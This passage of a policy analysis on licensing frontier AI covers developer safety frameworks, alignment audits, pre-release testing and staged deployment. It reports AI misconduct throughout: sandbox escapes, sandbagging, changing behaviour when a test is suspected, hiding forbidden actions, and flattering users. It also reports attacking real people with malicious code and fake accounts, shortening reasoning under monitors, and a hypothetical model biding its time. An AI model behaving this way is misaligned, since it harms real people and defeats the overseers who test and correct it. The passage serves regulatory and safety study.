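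Eight of the revisions came with a changelog, blog post or other summary of what had changed, but readers could not have identified 64 percent of the material changes from these summaries. The figure falls to 30 percent if a vague reference to the type of commitment counts as disclosure. Companies were also more likely to leave out a weakened commitment (70 percent) than a strengthened one (52 percent). Google DeepMind's definition of one threshold, for instance, had included the example of a doubling in the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The company replaced this with a comparison to unspecified "historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

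Zhu relied on Claude models for much of the classification, and no second person classified the changes independently. Other Claude models largely agreed with Zhu about the direction of changes but agreed less about whether a company had disclosed them, so the finding on loosening is more reliable than the one on undisclosed changes. Zhu also makes no comparison with other industries to show whether 64 percent is unusual.

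ARI charged that the three leading developers had walked back or worked around their commitments. It did not list the cases, but Zhu's counts support the charge of walking back. When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its framework, 56 of 60 changes to existing commitments loosened them. The count was 30 of 32 for OpenAI's second version and 17 of 24 for Google DeepMind's third, although most of the changes in DeepMind's next revision strengthened its commitments. Loosening is not always bad, since a company may learn that a commitment was a poor one. Anthropic published a long explanation when it gave up its commitments to unilateral pauses.

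It is much harder to say how often companies follow their frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of compliance remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard audits exist. The best available evidence concerns earlier voluntary commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies kept these inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

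SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. It requires large developers in California to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and it bars them from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. There is little sign so far that the law has made the frameworks firmer or changes to them easier to see. A reader could not identify 60 percent of the changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in five revisions afterward, but these are too few revisions to show whether the law had an effect. Zhu found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that lists changes across four versions, but it has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the list.

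### The case for documents

The best reason to require a framework is that it makes the developer decide how to respond to a bad result before getting one. Once a finished model is waiting and a rival is about to launch, managers will be tempted to reinterpret a worrying test. If the company has already published a threshold, it must either honor it or change the text.

This works only if outsiders notice the change. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information. When Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its framework, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the changelog and version history did not identify two of them.

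Documents also contain claims that other people can check. If a developer falsely writes that outside experts spent two weeks testing a model, the experts can contradict it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that such reports create a written record that regulators can use if safety claims later prove false. It concedes that a developer could understate the risks of an internal model that no outsider can examine, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak. Even if that is right, an honest report may miss misalignment that the developer has not detected.

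The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues on more practical grounds that regulation should start with mandatory transparency when a technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had taken almost four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

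Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the inquiry. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the safety case with an independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ. All three assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly addressed when the ministry accepted the document. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the document existed.

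Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many were so long that the main hazards were hard to find, and they were written to show that the equipment was safe rather than to find what could make it unsafe. Auditors tended to look at process rather than substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to an inquiry into a British rail disaster, saying that auditors would "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

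An AI regulator could easily repeat these mistakes. The Illinois audit will check a developer's compliance. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic limited its outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." A developer might also assume that a new model is safe because the last one caused no trouble, even though no AI model has a 30-year record.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a skillful and careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This conclusion is less reassuring for AI. An engineer who inspected the Nimrod properly could have seen that fuel might reach a hot pipe, but a developer at step 4 of the alignment case could look just as carefully and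 miss a fault.

### When a document changes what is built

Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with short "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also recommended giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in the writing. At an AI company, the equivalent would be the researchers who trained the model. They know the most about its faults and can still fix them, whereas a consultant who arrives just before release can only describe the finished model. But the researchers may also want to see the model released, so someone else has to look for flaws in their argument. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still failed, so this critic also needs the skill to find flaws and the authority to delay approval.

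How much a framework constrains a developer also depends on its wording. Suppose a developer tests whether its model tries to disable its monitoring, and the model does so in 5 of 1,000 trials. If the framework allows the developer to delay release "as appropriate," the developer can still release the model. But if the framework prohibits release at any rate above 1 in 1,000 until the developer has found the cause and retrained the model, releasing it without doing so would break the developer's commitment.

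From January 2027, New York could fine a developer for breaking the stricter promise. But a $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major release, and the law lets the developer choose the vaguer wording. A licensing body could prevent this by approving the threshold before training began and refusing to license a model that exceeded it.

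## Red-teaming and other tests before release

A threshold for release is useful only if its test can detect the fault the threshold is meant to limit. Suppose a safety framework bars the release of any model that disables its monitoring in more than 1 of 1,000 trials. A model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested would pass. Nearly all the licensing proposals require some testing before release, but they often use a single word, such as "evaluation", for tests for very different things.

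### Misuse, capability and alignment

In red-teaming for misuse, testers play the part of a criminal and try to get the model to help them, for example by presenting a request for malware as a homework question. They most want to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around a model's safety rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, records how long its experts need to find one. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

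A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of who is using it. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Developers use results like these to decide which safeguards a model needs.

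An alignment audit looks for aims that the developer did not intend. The auditors don't know beforehand what those aims might be, or whether the model has any. Someone testing for misuse can see at once that an attack has worked, because the model has written the malware, but an auditor who finds no unintended aims can't be sure that the model has none.

Good results in misuse red-teaming are weak evidence of alignment, because a model with hidden aims could also refuse every criminal request. The tests show how a model responds to such requests, but not what it would do on its own initiative in the middle of a long, innocent task.

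According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. But it also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity indicated that it recognized these actions as transgressive while taking them.

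Capability tests and alignment audits can be hard to tell apart because both may use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their written reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the results. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. For earlier models the figure was below 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all its runs.

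*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic that has a different purpose. The model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Nobody tells the model to escape, so the test measures what it is inclined to do. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside they misbehaved far less often than earlier models did. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

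Mythos 5.2 seems better than its predecessors at escaping a sandbox when told to, and less likely than Mythos 5 to exploit an escape when not told to. If a license required only "sandbox testing", the developer could choose whether to measure the ability to escape or the tendency to exploit an escape.

### Hidden objectives planted on purpose

Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model, so researchers try out alignment audits on models with planted faults.

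In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the best-known exercise of this kind, which Anthropic ran in 2025. They first trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned to give answers that, according to the documents, reward models would score highly, such as recipes with chocolate where it did not belong. It also exploited flaws from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit.

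Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, studied the model's internal activity and looked for prompts that would expose the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

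This was encouraging, but it involved only one model and only one team with restricted access, so skill could partly explain the difference between the teams. The model had also learned its objective from documents that described it, which left unusually clear evidence of the objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much such details matter. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned the behavior from documents about it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method on half and a stronger one on the rest.

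The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the share of successful runs for some of the tools.

| What the investigator could do | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Hold ordinary conversations with the model | 35.5% |
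| Also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Also adjust the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Also write the opening words of the model's answers, with help from a second AI | 51.6% |
| Also have the model write the user's messages, with help from a second AI | 53.2% |
| Also have the model continue plain text outside a chat, with help from a second AI | 58.0% |

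The best tool found the behavior in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned it from documents. Its advantage was modest on models that had learned the behavior from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. A real fault is more likely to arise because training rewarded it than because the model learned it from documents describing it, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how the tool would perform in a real audit.

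Tools for looking inside the model helped less than the 2025 game suggested. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, and did little for models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often underused a tool, or could not separate useful evidence from noise, even when the tool had produced the right clue. Human experts might do better. The investigator also had no access to the training data, which had helped the teams in 2025.

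Different tools also found different faults. Ordinary conversation exposed a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. The Petri transcripts exposed the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A regulator that relied on a single method would keep missing the same kinds of fault.

Every model in AuditBench had a flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by AISI that included sound models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests to hide an ability. The team also gave the models distracting habits, such as using double negatives or suddenly changing language, to confuse the testers.

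The three or four testers had 160 person-hours to question the five models and study their internal activity. They classified only one correctly. They wrongly flagged all three sound models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so a regulator that refused every flagged model would have licensed only a sandbagger. The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

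Training was the most useful method tested. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, even models that had been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, showed their full ability. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so the method was a poor way to identify sandbaggers. But a regulator doesn't need to prove that a model was sandbagging to find out how dangerous it could be. It could require developers to measure dangerous capabilities before and after a little training of this kind and use the higher score.

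Taylor and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from results on so few models. Their red team trained models to fool the testers, as a dishonest developer might. A fault that arose by accident could be easier to find. It could also be harder to remove, because the sandbagging models in the game were simple ones that underperformed unless given a password.

### Who tests, with what access and for how long

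A license would have to specify the testers' access in some detail, because permission to "access the model" might mean using the same chat window as a customer. The best tools in AuditBench worked without the weights but needed control over how text reached the model, which developers often withhold from customers. To find sandbagging, testers also need to be able to train the model.

METR (2026), an outside tester, assessed whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It had ten business days of online access to the model, with its reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. This access may have been adequate for that assessment, but in an alignment audit it would leave testers closer to the position of the team that failed in 2025 than to that of the three that succeeded.

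Broader access to a model increases the risk of theft, because thieves could target each additional copy of the weights. S.2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would let the government demand both weights and training data. A regulator could reduce the risk by sending testers to work on the developer's own computers, or by letting them train the model remotely without holding the weights.

The length of the review may matter less than the testers' access to the model. Review periods in the Senate bills run from 21 to 90 days, and a team of four would use up the 160 hours of the sandbagging game in one working week. But those testers had prepared most of their methods before the 160 hours began. A government team that first saw an unfamiliar type of model on day one could easily spend three weeks getting its tools to work.

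Tests of an early version may not show how the released model will behave, because later training can change its behavior. METR (2026), for example, examined an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to September 23, almost seven weeks before it published them in November. A license could require testers to repeat at least some of their work on the version that customers will use.

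Every choice of tester has drawbacks. The developer's own staff know the model best, but their employer wants to release it. METR, an outside evaluator, worked on Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 without pay, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A license could let the developer correct errors and remove secrets but leave the conclusions to the tester.

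A licensing system would need more than one qualified tester, because a government tester may have to suspend its work. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that models had acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It was ready to resume most of its work around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If developers had needed those tests to get a license, their releases would have had to wait about two months unless the regulator waived the requirement.

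Outside reviewers can help even before they start work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cyber tests. The search found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic discovered the omission while collecting material to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

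### When a model suspects a test

The planted faults in these experiments were present during the audit, but a model with evaluation awareness may show its fault only when it thinks it isn't being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

That figure doesn't show that the model was misbehaving, or even that it believed it was in a test. A perfectly aligned model might also notice that a scenario looks artificial. Regulators mainly need to know whether the suspicion changes what the model does.

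*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators reviewed transcripts of the company's automated audits using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The share was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior.

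peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly on a small scale. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a task designed to tempt it into cheating, it took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with cheating in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

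peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison uses one line in one task, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing. Still, the result shows how badly a test could mislead. If a regulator refused any model that cheated more than 10 percent of the time, Fable 5.2 would pass when told about the benchmark and fail by a wide margin otherwise.

Evaluation awareness also makes the sandbox results harder to interpret. The fall from 39 percent to 3.1 percent could mean that Anthropic trained a better model, or that the newer model is better at recognizing when it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains newer models' improved behavior in another test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more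 often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

At least some of the improvement is probably real. Opus 5.5 did about as well in the sandbox as Mythos 5.2, although awareness of being tested influenced its choices less often. Mythos 5 also showed significant awareness of being tested and misbehaved anyway. But these comparisons are between different models, and nobody has yet published an experiment that separates real improvement from the effect of test awareness.

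Testers can try to get around the problem by reading a model's reasoning, where it may state that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can also solve harder problems than earlier models without writing anything down. It solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way.

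AISI had expected something like this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how audits, monitoring and investigations might become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. A license that relied on visible reasoning could therefore lose much of its value within a few generations of models, even if its terms stayed the same.

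### Screening the training data

Some proposals would regulate a model's training data as well as its outputs. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, for example, would require a data governance program, which might record where the data came from and screen out material that could teach the model something harmful.

Screening is a sensible protection against misuse. A developer that removes detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus makes it harder for the model to pass them on. The case for screening against misalignment is much weaker.

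*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) had already shown one way this can happen. A misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and a second model trained on the rest became misaligned too. This worked only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary data has the same effect. Still, it shows that a developer can't establish that a model is aligned by certifying that its training data passed a screen. The same weakness would help an outsider trying to poison the data, so it is a problem for security rules too.

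The finding matters more as developers use AI models to write training data for later models. A misaligned model could pass its faults on to them through data that looks harmless to every reviewer.

Rules that require developers to keep training data seem more useful for alignment than rules that require them to screen it. The successful teams in 2025 could search the model's training data for what might explain its strange behavior. A license could require developers to keep the data in searchable form and record which models trained on which parts of it. The same rule should cover the programs that scored the model's answers, since a developer can train on clean text and still reward cheating. Without these records, an auditor who noticed a fault might never find its source, though the records would not prevent the fault itself.

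### What imperfect tests still catch

Supporters of testing can reply that a test doesn't have to catch every misaligned model to be worth requiring. An incident in July 2026 supports them. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access to measure its skill. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

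Mythos 5 often behaved this way while reasoning that its targets were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. So a model can fail a test even when it suspects it is being tested. Tests can catch this careless kind of misalignment, which is common enough that the investigation found similar behavior in models from other companies.

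Even a weak test can reduce the share of licensed models that are misaligned. If the test in the earlier worked example caught 35.5 percent of misaligned models, the rate for ordinary conversation in AuditBench, instead of 60 percent, about 15 percent of licensed models would be misaligned. The share was 10 percent in the example and would be 20 percent without a license. But this calculation assumes that testers wrongly flag only 10 percent of aligned models, and in the sandbagging game they wrongly flagged all of them.

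The reply is strongest for today's careless models and weakest for models that hide their aims well, the kind people fear most. Developers will also tend to fix the faults that tests reveal, so after several generations of testing, most of the remaining faults will be ones the tests miss. Regulators should therefore give much more weight to a failure than to a pass. They can refuse a license because a model failed a test, but should require more than a pass on that test to grant one.

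### Rules that preserve a test's value

A developer that knows the exact test can train its model to pass, so a regulator would have to withhold some tests. S.2938 would have the government arrange independent assessments and "blind model evaluations" as far as feasible. Keeping tests secret is hard when outsiders test a model over the internet, because their questions arrive on the developer's computers, and the developer could save and train on them. The regulator could run its withheld tests on hardware that the developer can't monitor, or forbid the developer to train on anything the testers send. Otherwise, the regulator should assume that it can use each test only once.

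Testers could also run every important test twice, once with a plain statement that it is a test and once without, as peralice did. Comparing the results would give a measure of evaluation awareness and require little beyond the extra computing. The regulator could treat a large gap as a failure, whatever the scores. It would need to vary the wording of the statement, because a developer could easily train a model to ignore one familiar sentence. A small gap would be inconclusive, since a model might recognize both versions as tests.

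The most important rule after a failure is that the developer must look for the cause before training the model further. For example, when AISI investigated Mythos 5, its researchers rebuilt the original exercise as a simulation, ran the model in it repeatedly, studied its reasoning and asked it which actions the rules allowed. They also ran other companies' models, which showed that the fault was not limited to one developer. Anthropic did a separate analysis, so the two organizations could check each other's conclusions.

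The license should also bar developers from dismissing a failure because the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even then. Mythos 5 thought its targets were simulated when they were real people, so a model with the same belief could do damage outside a test.

If the developer finds out why the model failed a test and retrains it, the license should forbid the developer to train on that test or close copies of it. The license should also require the developer to disclose every version it tested along the way.

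A developer that does not find the cause of a fault might propose to contain it instead. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report holes, reduced how often models reached outside a sandbox by up to 96 percent. Anthropic also used the test to tune a program that checks a model's actions before they run. A regulator might accept such measures for a limited release. But the model would still have whatever tendency made it reach outside the sandbox, and the license should record that tendency rather than list the failure as fixed.

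All this takes time that the Senate bills may not allow. AISI identified its incident in July and published its investigation of the model's alignment on October 23, nearly three months later. Warner's bills would give the government 21 or 45 days with a model before release. Unless the regulator can pause the review period after a failure, a developer could release the model before anyone knew why it had failed.

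## Staged deployment

In staged deployment, a developer releases a model in steps, with a decision before each one. A regulator that runs out of time to test a model could approve a small release, then decide on a larger one after seeing how the model behaves. Staged deployment doesn't require a test that can certify alignment, but someone has to notice faults and be willing to stop the rollout.

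### Five points at which a license could apply

| Permission needed before | What the decision could rest on | What the developer could still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Behavior of smaller models; plans for security and monitoring | Everything, since the model does not exist yet |
| Use inside the company | Tests of the trained model | Employees' access, but not work the model has already done |
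| Release to selected customers | Records of internal use | Access for a short list of customers |
| Public release | Records from the selected customers | Access, but not the effects on the public |
| Publication of the weights | Records of public use | Almost nothing |

The evidence generally improves with each stage, but the developer can undo less. Before training, a regulator could judge only from smaller models. OpenAI made this kind of decision for itself in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers, while it used smaller-scale training to study how models behaved.

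Staged deployment differs from a delay, which only moves the release date, and from a permanent restriction, which keeps a model from some group whatever its first users find. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model while it strengthened the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The extra time was useful, but OpenAI could not learn from the delay how customers would use the model.

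Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra in phases on September 3, starting with businesses. A phased release like this is staged deployment only if bad results in the first phase could stop the second. If the developer has already fixed the date of the public release, the phases only delay access for everyone else. A regulator could make the stages binding with a tiered license like the one in the Romney framework.

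### Use inside the company

S.5616, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, defines "deploy" as providing access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". Hawley and Blumenthal's S.2938, introduced nine months later, uses the same words. Under either bill, a company could let all its staff use a new model without asking permission.

The definition works fairly well for misuse, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, but poorly for misalignment, because a model can do damage even if it has no customers. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the breach at Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

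The gap also matters because models now do much of their developers' research. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still set the priorities and judged the results. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help.

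Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic may never release. Employees use both models "heavily" for coding, long independent tasks and generating data. A license that applied only at release would not cover Model 2, even if Model 2 passed faults on to the models it helped to build.

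*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often give internal models fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Some will comply with any request, and some can edit the company's code or start training runs. Letting employees use a model before the public does makes sense as a guard against misuse, since employees are easier to vet than strangers, but it may put the riskiest stage first if the concern is misalignment.

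Kwon and Casper also write that S.2938 has no way to enforce its rules on systems that stay inside a company. This goes slightly too far, because the bill's daily fine also applies to a developer that refuses to take part in government testing. But the Energy Department would have to know that a model existed before asking for it, and the bill doesn't require developers to register their models. S.5616 covers only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a company could argue that a purely internal model was exempt even from the bill's security standards.

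California and New York also define deployment as giving a model to a third party, but they separately require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither state defines "extensively". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's law covers internal use. Congress could avoid this ambiguity by explicitly counting a company's own use of an AI system as deployment, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that some existing legal frameworks do.

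Requiring permission for all internal use would be impractical. A developer has to run a model to test it, and Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Internal models also change continually, often without a clear moment when experiment becomes use. A license could instead regulate access, requiring permission before a developer lets a model change important code without review, start training runs or write training data for its successors. Companies can impose such limits on themselves. In August OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

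### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company learned at each stage. The automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. A small number of users then tried the update and seemed to like it.

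OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. It began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. By April 27 something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The model's flattery was a fault in alignment rather than a risk of misuse, because OpenAI's own guidelines discourage flattery and users had done nothing to provoke it. OpenAI initially attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

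The small trial had much the same weakness as the training. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A regulator therefore has to consider what a developer measures at each stage as well as how many people take part.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic found alignment faults in Mythos Preview before its official release. According to the system card of April 7, 2026, the company first kept the model from most employees for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen sets of tests. They found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic made it available for internal use on February 24.

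A few dozen significant incidents followed. One early version posted internal technical material on a public web page against the wishes of the employee it was working for. Another, asked to stop one evaluation job, shut down every user's similar jobs. Early versions also did something they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response and reports that the final version behaves much better, though the tendencies have not completely disappeared.

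The 24-hour review missed the worst of this behavior because it was rare and tended to appear in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated tests simulated poorly. The small group of testers also gave the model less varied work than the whole company later did. Some outside partners also tried early versions but reported no serious alignment incidents.

On April 7 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because of the risk of misuse. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In June Anthropic released the next generation as Mythos 5, which remained restricted, and Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as a public version with safeguards.

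More alignment faults appeared later. In AISI's hacking exercise in July, Mythos 5 acted against real people, and in October Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. By then, according to Axios, the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Mythos Preview is good evidence for staged deployment, because Anthropic found serious faults while few outsiders had access to the model, and so could retrain it before the official release. But Anthropic found the faults through internal use, and neither S.5616 nor S.2938 would require permission for that stage.

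### Whether faults show early and harm can be undone

The case for staged deployment depends on four premises: faults appear at small scale, the developer can undo the harm, behavior at small scale predicts behavior at large scale, and someone is obliged to stop the deployment when a fault appears.

Common faults usually show early, but rare ones may not. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a trial of 10,000 sessions has about a 10 percent chance of producing it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 300,000 sessions. In a public release with 10 million sessions a day, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day. A license could therefore set the length of a stage by usage rather than by days, although someone would still have to notice the fault when it occurred.

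OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update quickly because the model ran on computers it controlled, but it could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Internal use can also have lasting effects. If a misaligned model has written training data for its successor, switching off the first model does not repair the second.

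Publishing the weights is irreversible. A commentator named Roetzer made this point about the GPT-4o update, telling the Marketing AI Institute that "if this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." A developer could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to switch to it, and other people might already have built products on the faulty one. A regulator should therefore demand the most evidence before this stage, including evidence from public use while the developer still controlled the weights.

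### A model that waits

For alignment, the weakest premise of staged deployment is that small-scale behavior predicts large-scale behavior. A model might have an aim its developer did not intend and be able to estimate how much it would gain by pursuing that aim openly. While it serves a few hundred customers, misbehaving would gain it little and would probably lead to retraining, so it would do its work well. After a public release, or once it controls important systems, it could gain much more by misbehaving.

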